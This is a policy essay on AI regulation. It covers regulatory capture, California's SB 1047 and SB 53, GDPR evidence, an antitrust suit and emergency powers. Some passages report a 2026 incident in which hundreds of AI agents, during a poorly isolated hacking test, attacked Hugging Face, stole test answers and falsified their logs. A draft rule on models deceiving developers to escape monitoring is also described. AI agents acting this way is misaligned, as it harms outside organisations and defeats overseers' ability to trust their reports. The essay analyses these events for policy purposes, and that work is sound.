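The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that established firms often want regulation because licences and similar rules can keep competitors out. These firms tend to get it because each has a lot to gain and lobbies hard, while each consumer loses too little to organise against it. Later scholars extended the theory to industries that obtain weak rules or lax enforcement.

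Most people who warn of capture in AI policy still mean Stigler's version. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for start-ups under the name "Little Tech", and supporters of open models such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these warnings because they suit the businesses that make them. That commercial interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it. Supporters of open models particularly worry about rules that hold a developer responsible for how people use its model, since nobody can supervise a model that strangers have downloaded and altered. SB 53 imposes no such general duty.

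*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawyers, health care companies, universities and other groups whose work AI threatens could also try to influence a central AI regulator. If they succeeded, the rules might hold back every AI developer, including the largest. Stigler's theory would still apply, but the established firms seeking protection would be outside the AI industry.

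David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, the company's chief executive replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less revenue, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

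Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. He said an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences, and that models would have to wait in line for testing and approval. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. The comparison is poor because very few companies can build frontier models, whereas a city that loses one restaurant still has thousands. But Sacks was describing a licensing system, so his argument, like Thierer's comparison with nuclear power, is much weaker against disclosure rules than against binding limits.

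### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of entrenchment come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that regulators began enforcing on 25 May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracks more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

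In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues report that vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained share, and attribute the shift to websites' choice of vendors rather than to visitors refusing consent. The shift happened within a week. Cautious customers could drop small suppliers that quickly, but compliance costs would probably take longer to drive those suppliers out of business. The 2022 version adds that the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely.

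Smartphone apps suffered more lasting damage. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and conclude that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, reports that the number of newcomers that became successful also fell by more than 40%. This suggests that the law deterred some apps people would have wanted, though others may have been ones nobody would have missed.

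In the study's model of the app market, the law reduces app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, and the remaining apps did become less intrusive. It also covers only losses to users, so it doesn't show how much large developers gained.

These results are only a rough guide to frontier AI laws. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including lone app developers, and it restricts what they may do with the data. SB 53's heavier duties apply to a handful of companies and mostly require documents. The app study therefore reveals little about a law that exempts small AI developers. It would be much more relevant to, for example, a state law that regulated every business using AI to screen job applicants.

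The vendor study applies better here, because customers can prefer large suppliers whether or not the law covers small ones. But a website that chose a careless vendor could itself be penalized under the GDPR, while a company that buys a model from an exempt developer doesn't break SB 53 and so has less reason to choose a large supplier. Any shift toward the largest AI developers should therefore be weaker than the 2018 shift toward large web vendors, which mostly faded within months.

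### Research on capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three said that developers did not yet aim to build barriers through regulation because they had not succeeded commercially. Another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

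The first reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's revenue shows. The second still partly holds, although cheaper training would weaken it. Most of the experts also did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. These opinions came from a small sample and were gathered before any American frontier AI law existed, so they are better evidence of what informed people worried about than of what later happened.

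Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, analysed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to strained readings of existing law. The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. Companies that wanted rules to keep out competitors would not usually argue this way. But journalists may find a company fighting a rule more newsworthy than one quietly helping to draft it. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

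Written comments to federal agencies are a more complete record, at least of what companies say in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government requests and proposals concerning AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This contradicts one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

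Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture information through comments alone. Private meetings remain a possible route, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought much of the influence lay there. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since a developer's unpublished test results may persuade an official more than twenty academic papers would.

### Who lobbied for what in California

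Anthropic pressed for changes that softened SB 1047, even though the bill was its best opportunity if it wanted strict rules that only it could meet. The bill would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that after legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. He later told KQED that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and would soon have become outdated. Anthropic's effort to soften the bill is evidence against Sacks's accusation, but it is not conclusive, because a company can also soften a rule until it matches what the company already does.

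Anthropic was the only frontier developer among SB 53's registered supporters. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2025 urging him not to adopt rules that might drive start-ups out of California. The letter did not mention SB 53, and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage", according to AINews. SB 53 put its main burdens on large companies, so harm to start-ups was an odd reason to oppose it.

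Several business groups opposed SB 53 or demanded amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations criticised the size exemption. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and cited DeepSeek. The state's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The objection is reasonable on safety grounds, but extending the heavier duties to small developers would have made the law more likely to entrench the largest ones. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed said that large companies often have the most control over what trade associations say.

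The legislature narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents. The table lists the main changes reported by the Assembly committee.

| Provision | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general could do it by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
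| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader categories | Some categories apply only if harm results |

Only the higher revenue threshold is aimed at smaller companies. The other changes mostly helped the largest ones, which is what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. The change to the incident categories may have mattered most, because nobody was reported injured in the Hugging Face breach.

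Anthropic has announced that its first chief global affairs officer will be Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the expert group whose report SB 53 was meant to put into law. The appointment doesn't show that he favoured the company while leading the group, and the group's warning about size thresholds went against an exemption that Anthropic supported. Still, an official who hopes to work in the industry later has a reason not to offend it.

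### Do size thresholds solve the problem?

Defenders of SB 53 argue that its thresholds keep it from entrenching the largest developers. Most start-ups never reach the computing threshold, so the $2 million in the earlier example would be zero for them. A start-up that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

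A successful start-up may not stay exempt for long. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. At that pace, a company with $100 million would reach SB 53's $500 million threshold in about seven and a half months. It would have a little longer to prepare, because SB 53 counts revenue over the previous calendar year. A $2 million compliance cost would then be at most 0.4% of its revenue, so it would have little reason to turn away customers to stay exempt. Crossing the threshold is therefore a minor problem unless compliance costs far more than $2 million.

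Start-ups that build on other companies' models are mostly exempt too. SB 53 counts only the computing that a developer itself uses or intends to use, so it doesn't cover a small company that adapts an open-weight model with a little extra training. The trade associations were worried instead about the original developer, and wanted the law to make clear that its duties end once an unrelated company has substantially modified the model. If large developers feared being held responsible for such changes, they might release fewer open models, and start-ups would lose a cheap starting point even though the law doesn't cover them.

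Contracts are the most plausible way for the rules to burden companies they exempt, and a threshold in a statute can't prevent that. A developer that has 15 days to report an incident may require its business customers to tell it about problems within two days. It could also demand the right to inspect how they use its model, or make them pay for certain losses. Large customers can make demands too, such as asking every supplier for a safety framework like the ones SB 53 requires. A start-up with $20 million in revenue might then spend 10% of it on paperwork that the law doesn't require. No study seems to have measured how common such terms are in AI contracts, so this remains a guess.

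Thresholds also don't reduce unequal access to officials, and they may increase it, since a state that regulates only five or six companies will mostly talk to those companies. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments and civil society develop their own technical expertise. Government testing, one of the early measures that critics suspect of encouraging capture, builds this expertise within government and could also make officials less dependent on industry.

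### The antitrust suit

Four subscribers have accused the largest developers of protecting themselves without the help of a law. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

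The plaintiffs' case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each responded publicly in agreement. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

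Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The plaintiffs will probably use that remark, but four executives publicly praising an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared schedule or a promise to hold back a particular model would be.

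The alleged deal is also an unusual kind of entrenchment, because smaller rivals could catch up if only the four leaders slowed down. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it bound those rivals too, or if the leaders mainly feared competition from each other. Subscribers could still be worse off in the meantime, which is the harm the plaintiffs allege.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements that nobody outside the companies controls. They are not challenging reporting laws, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By their reasoning, a public statute is a more legitimate way to restrain the industry, even if the largest companies lobbied for it. A ruling in their favour could make developers nervous about sharing safety information directly with each other, which would make it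 more useful to have a government office pass on warnings.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Market share alone won't show whether SB 53 entrenches large developers. Amodei expects AI to concentrate economic power because computing is so expensive, so the largest companies might gain market share even without the law.

California could ask covered companies what they actually spend on compliance, which would be more informative. If they spend about $2 million a year each, fixed costs are a weak objection to the law. The revenue threshold would be too low if each spends $50 million, because a developer that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance.

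Researchers could look for the seal-of-quality effect by comparing business customers with consumers, who read safety frameworks and audit reports less often. If these documents favour large developers, exempt companies should have lost business customers faster than they lost consumers since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Researchers will have another test when Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, because an auditor's report looks more like a seal of approval than a framework the company wrote itself.

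Comparing AI supply contracts from before and after 2026 would show whether large developers are passing their duties on to smaller firms. The number of new companies training models above 10^26 operations is also relevant, but there are so few that one bankruptcy or one large investment could change the trend. Interviews with founders and investors who decided not to train such a model could help explain the numbers. If the interviewees mention the price of chips but never SB 53, Sacks's charge will be hard to defend.

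## Does transparency lead to binding limits or replace them?

A disclosure law could also help the largest developers by making a stricter law less likely. Advocates of binding limits fear that legislators who have passed one AI safety law will treat the matter as settled. Supporters of disclosure expect that officials will find it easier to write sensible limits after reading companies' reports for a few years. California is the best available test. In just over two years, its governor vetoed a bill containing a limit, signed a law that relied on disclosure, and asked for new limits after AI models attacked outside organisations.

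### How disclosure could block limits

Part of the worry is that a disclosure law lets legislators tell voters they have acted, at little cost to the state. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that this helps explain why such laws are so common. Disclosure appeals both to people who distrust companies and to people who distrust regulators. When it fails, legislators often respond by requiring more disclosure.

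Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about documents meant for ordinary people, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, and their criticism is that hardly anyone reads them. That criticism applies less to California's SB 53, since the state pays officials to read incident reports. Their explanation of why legislators like disclosure fits SB 53 much better.

SB 53 also lets large developers write the standard for their own conduct, because it requires each one to follow its own safety framework. If judges, customers and later legislators come to regard these frameworks as normal practice, companies will have chosen the starting point for any stricter rule.

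Finally, a light law may use up a rare chance to pass binding limits. Public alarm about a technology rises after an accident and then fades, and a legislature can pass only a limited number of difficult bills in a year. A governor who has just signed one AI law can reasonably ask campaigners to wait and see how it works. If the law fails, the public may have lost interest by the time the failure is clear.

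### How disclosure could prepare for limits

On the rival view, a disclosure law provides evidence, staff and a statute that the state can later strengthen. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, called the bill's transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" that would help target later regulation, according to San Francisco Public Press. Ziosi, Singer and others likewise present SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma in a Carnegie Endowment report.

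Having staff and a statute in place matters because a legislature rarely writes a complicated law well on its first attempt. Once an office is receiving reports, its staff learn which definitions cause trouble, and companies have already worked out whether the law covers them. Legislators can then debate a few amendments, which is easier than debating a whole new system.

At least one prominent supporter of early measures has since backed limits. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called California's November 2026 proposals "excellent" and singled out their treatment of self-improving AI and emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America. His reaction is evidence against the idea that supporters of disclosure only want to avoid limits. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have other reasons to stop at disclosure.

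### What SB 1047 contained

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he describes the first, SB 1047, as a liability law and the second, SB 53, as a transparency law. The bills do differ, but less than those labels suggest.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent that harm.

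The bill then set a binding limit by barring developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and "reasonable evaluation", if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. It left the courts to interpret "unreasonable". The bill also required yearly outside audits from January 2026, gave the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols, and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve updated thresholds.

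Much of this resembles SB 53. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* points out that most of the safeguards in SB 1047 came down to companies having a policy, disclosing it and following it. But a company that wrote a weak policy under SB 1047 would still have owed a duty of reasonable care, and a court could have compared its policy with those of its competitors. Under SB 53, a company that follows a weak framework has mostly complied with the law.

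### The 2024 veto

The bill passed both houses in August 2024, although 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it and called the dangers "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a law for California alone might be justified. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, and he wanted any framework to be based on an empirical analysis of where capabilities were heading.

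Critics of disclosure laws also worry about false security, and Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies at least as well to SB 53, which he later signed. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, and it reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. His complaint about thresholds therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53's lighter duties and industry's much stronger opposition to SB 1047 probably explain more.

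### How SB 53 lost its broader reporting rules

After the veto, Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the recommendations of Newsom's expert group into law. The draft before the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025 was considerably stronger than the final version. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt; a loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money; and any attempt by a model to deceive its developer to escape monitoring, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception.

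Under that draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it. Some agents falsified their logs, and the draft did not require deception to increase catastrophic risk before it had to be reported. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the model had used enough computing power to be covered.

Legislators narrowed these categories on 5 September 2025. When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had proposed each change and why, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". A spokesperson for Wiener had said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics took part in the discussions.

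California therefore missed the Hugging Face attack partly because it passed a weaker disclosure law than the one it had drafted. A state can choose disclosure over limits without making the disclosure this narrow, but companies that would have fought a limit also fought the reporting requirements. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes how industry objections shifted from liability in 2024 to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws under the new bill in 2025. Legislators who choose disclosure to avoid a fight may still face one, and may end up with less information than they first sought.

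### The change of direction in 2026

For most of its first year, SB 53 served as a substitute for binding limits, as critics had predicted. After the OpenAI attacks, Mission Local asked about the veto, and Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Newsom then began to update it. On 18 September 2026 he signed Executive Order N-9-26, asking state agencies for recommendations within two months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, a wider definition of reportable incidents, and a way to shut models down. Several of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed.

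The order also told agencies to speed up implementation of two laws Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. Companies can choose whether to hire one. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit is relevant to the company's liability but doesn't settle it. The state must publish its criteria for approving these organisations by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register with the state and meet independence standards, starting in 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit.

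These two laws fit the substitution critique well. Legislators had removed mandatory audits from SB 53, and a year later they passed rules for auditors, though no frontier developer in the state had to hire one. But the laws could also make a later mandate more useful. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that build them. A state that required audits without rules on independence might get reports from auditors who depended on the developer for their next contract.

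However, if legislators passed an audit mandate in 2027 and it took effect the following January, companies would be hiring auditors a year before AB 1405's register opened. Newsom's order to move faster might close that gap.

The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and the state would have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom presented the proposals in Washington as a blueprint for legislation. The table compares the proposals with the two earlier bills.

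| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Developer writes a protocol but must also take reasonable care | Developer writes a framework and follows it | State sets a minimum standard |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | None required | Required from training to deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even without harm | Usually within 15 days, and mostly after harm | Wider categories |
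| Risky models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit on release | Emergency shutdown power |
| Self-improving AI | Protocol must address the danger | No specific limit | Power to cap development and use |

The recommendations go further than SB 1047, which let companies write their own protocols and did not cap self-improvement, but they are only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", but the bills that followed in December, SB 27 and AB 1, have not become law.

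### What SB 1047 would have required in July 2026

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because several kinds of events would have triggered a report. The bill's text mostly supports him. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of a developer's controls, even if nobody was injured.

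OpenAI would have had one good argument against reporting. An incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, and the company could have said that stealing test answers did not make mass casualties more likely. A prosecutor could have replied that about 700 agents had just carried out an unauthorised cyberattack together, and that similar behaviour against a different target could cause such harm. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, but it would still have been unclear how much computing the internal model used.

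If the duty applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe an incident had happened. It is unclear when that was. If the irregular activity it detected in May was enough, the state would have learned of the incident roughly two months before the public did. The attorney general could also have requested the company's unredacted safety protocol. SB 53, by contrast, gives officials no right to see what a company has redacted, according to San Francisco Public Press.

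The bill's central limit probably would not have stopped the test, because it exempted reasonable evaluation and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The state could have argued that a hacking test with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment was not reasonable, but only after the attack. The audits might not have helped either, because the first ones were due during 2026 and an auditor might not have finished by July.

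SB 1047 would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to be careful. If a violation damaged property or threatened public safety, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The state would still have had to prove that the company broke a duty, since losing control of a model was not a violation in itself.

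A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by "about two years". That estimate is about right for audits, which would have begun in January 2026 under the bill and are now unlikely to begin before January 2028 unless legislators pass an urgent bill. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI.

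### Which prediction fits California?

SB 53 did not directly replace SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the earlier bill a year before he signed the later one, so legislators in 2025 were mostly choosing between a light law and none. The critique is stronger if the prospect of a light law made the veto easier. Newsom's promise in his veto message to keep working on legislation may have had that effect, but we can't know what he would have done without it.

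SB 53 also did not hold off calls for stronger regulation for long. Less than 14 months after signing it, Newsom was asking for broader powers than the ones he had refused. But he changed his position only after a series of attacks by AI models, and a state with no law at all might have reacted just as quickly.

The Hugging Face attack and the other incidents that changed Newsom's mind became public without SB 53, so supporters of disclosure can't credit the law with that evidence. Companies' confidential summaries may have informed the recommendations, but nothing public indicates that they did.

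The statute was more useful, because an enacted law that companies already follow is a better starting point than a vetoed bill. Newsom's order called for independent checks of frameworks that companies already had under SB 53, and for changes to a definition that officials had just seen fail. AB 1 would amend the same law. This advantage is easy to exaggerate, since legislators could also have copied text from SB 1047, and SB 53 contains nothing like a cap on self-improvement. SB 1047 would also have created a board, which would have given the state more staff with relevant duties.

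New York provides better evidence that transparency can replace binding limits. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 forbade releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and San Francisco Public Press reported fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Before the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. They removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for repeat offences to $3 million. Companies would have lobbied against the ban anyway, but SB 53 gave them and the governor an existing law to use as an alternative. A light law in one state can therefore weaken limits in another, even if it leads to stronger limits at home.

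### Disclosure in other fields

Environmental law offers the most encouraging example for supporters of disclosure. In 1986, two years after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but the inventory itself does not limit those releases.

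The government published the first figures in 1989. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

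Some of that decline was not real. Some Massachusetts factories stopped reporting a chemical because they used slightly less than the threshold amount, so their releases disappeared from the data without necessarily stopping. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), environmental economist Lori Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the state's apparent decline. A developer just below 10^26 operations would disappear from SB 53's reports in the same way.

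Limits followed the inventory quickly. Its first figures showed that factories had put about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987, far more than many people had expected. In November 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require controls on 189 hazardous pollutants, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency had set standards for only seven in the previous twenty years. Congress had already been arguing about air pollution for a decade, so the inventory was not the only cause, but it gave supporters of limits a large, credible number at the right moment.

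SB 53 is unlikely to produce such a number. The inventory named each factory and used a unit anyone could compare, so neighbours, journalists and investors could act on it. California will publish an anonymised summary of incidents that differ in kind and seriousness, so readers won't be able to tell which company is getting worse.

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares 18 transparency policies and finds that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies then notice the change in behaviour and respond. Policies tended to decay unless some group had a lasting interest in improving them. Some AI safety organisations have that interest in SB 53, but the law's most detailed information goes to officials who have few decisions to make with it.

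The best-known success in this literature is now in doubt. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found a similar fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the grades appeared, so admissions would have fallen even without them. Researchers studying SB 53 will probably have the same difficulty isolating its effect, because much else about AI was changing in the year it took effect.

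### Rules that require companies to plan

SB 53's duty to write and follow a safety framework is less like a pollution register than like what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article of that name. Under this approach, a government requires companies to study their own operations and plan improvements, rather than telling them which equipment to use or capping the harm they cause. Coglianese and Lazer argue that it suits industries where companies differ a lot and officials can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI fits that description. They also warn that a company may plan badly, or only on paper, if its own interests conflict with the public's.

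In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Bennear tested whether planning rules work. Fourteen US states had required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, but most did not require them to carry out the plans. She compared about 31,000 factories before and after the rules, in states with and without them. Factories under the rules reduced their reported releases by roughly 30% more than similar factories elsewhere, but the effect faded after about six years. One explanation is that managers found the cheap improvements first and had few left.

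A planning rule can therefore reduce harm for several years without a limit, which neither side's prediction allows for. If SB 53's frameworks had a similar effect, the law would be a useful partial substitute for limits. But factories often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, while an AI company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers, so it has weaker private reasons to plan well. AI also changes a lot in six years.

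### Europe's combination of disclosure and enforcement

The European Union adopted disclosure requirements and binding limits in the same law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as report on them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

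In one respect, the EU's rules give the public less information than California's do. Transformer notes that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must write safety frameworks but need not publish them in full. European disclosure is mainly for the regulator, which can act on what it reads.

After the 2026 incidents, the EU's AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic under powers it already had, while California had to commission recommendations and prepare bills. The EU has therefore done more to ensure that officials can act on a warning in time. But its law took years to negotiate, and the law's definition of a serious incident fits AI models badly. The Commission has also not yet publicly restricted or withdrawn a frontier model, so the value of its stronger powers remains unproven.

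### What would settle the question

California's 2027 session will provide the next evidence. If legislators pass only wider reporting rules and voluntary audits, despite a year of incidents and a sympathetic governor, the substitution critique will look much stronger. A law with state-set standards or a working cap would count against it, though it would not prove that SB 53 helped.

Researchers could assess whether SB 53 helped by tracing where each new provision came from. The Office of Emergency Services could say, without naming companies, which proposals drew on reports it had received. If companies' lobbying letters argue that SB 53 should have more time to work before the state adds limits, they are using the law to delay further limits, as its critics feared. The law's supporters will have their first clear success if legislators can cite patterns in its reports that nobody outside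 the state government knew about.

Comparing states would be harder, because those most worried about AI are likely to pass both disclosure laws and binding limits. A fairer comparison would measure how long each government takes to respond to the same incident. If California, New York and Illinois adopt binding rules much sooner after the next serious attack than equally worried states without disclosure laws, the disclosure laws probably helped them act faster.

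## Emergency powers and agreed triggers for acting

Newsom's agencies published their recommendations four months after the Hugging Face breach became public, and a law based on them would normally take effect in January 2028. A government that postpones binding limits needs a faster way to impose them, such as a standby authority, a legal power that legislators enact in advance and officials may use only in a defined emergency.

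In the earlier worked example, waiting made sense only if the chance of a timely response was above about 0.61. Suppose a report reveals the danger 85% of the time, officials then understand it 85% of the time, and the government can act fast enough in only half of those cases. The chance of a timely response is then 0.36, and waiting has an expected cost of 14.5, compared with 10 for immediate limits. If a standby authority allowed the government to act fast enough in 90% of those cases instead of 50%, the chance of a timely response would be 0.65 and the expected cost of waiting would fall to 9.3.

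Officials will sometimes use such a power by mistake. The false alarms in the earlier example raised the threshold for acting to 0.72, so 0.65 would no longer be enough. But that calculation assumes each false alarm does as much harm as permanent limits. An order that ends after six weeks should do much less harm, which is a strong argument for short time limits.

California's SB 53 includes no emergency power. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that transparency and slow standard-setting may not protect the public from unexpected dangers, even if officials learn about them. Legal power is also not enough on its own, since an order is useless if nobody can carry it out.

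### What existing US law allows

The federal government already has some powers that it could stretch to cover a dangerous model. LawAI reviewed them in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and concluded that they can't replace a law written for the purpose. The table covers the most promising powers.

| Power | What it could compel | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Companies must answer questions about training, security and test results | It collects information and can't stop a model |
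| Defense Production Act, Title I | Companies must put government orders first; officials might also redirect chips or computing | Congress wrote it to get goods produced, and courts have rarely tested its broadest powers |
| Export rules | A company needs a licence before foreigners can have controlled software or data | They generally don't cover software that anyone can download |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block dealings that involve foreign interests | The threat must come largely from abroad |

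Officials could in theory use Title I of the Defense Production Act to reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions. LawAI says this would be more aggressive than any past use of the law and thinks it is unlikely. The government used Title I during the Covid-19 pandemic to speed up production of masks and ventilators, but using it to hold back an industry would be new.

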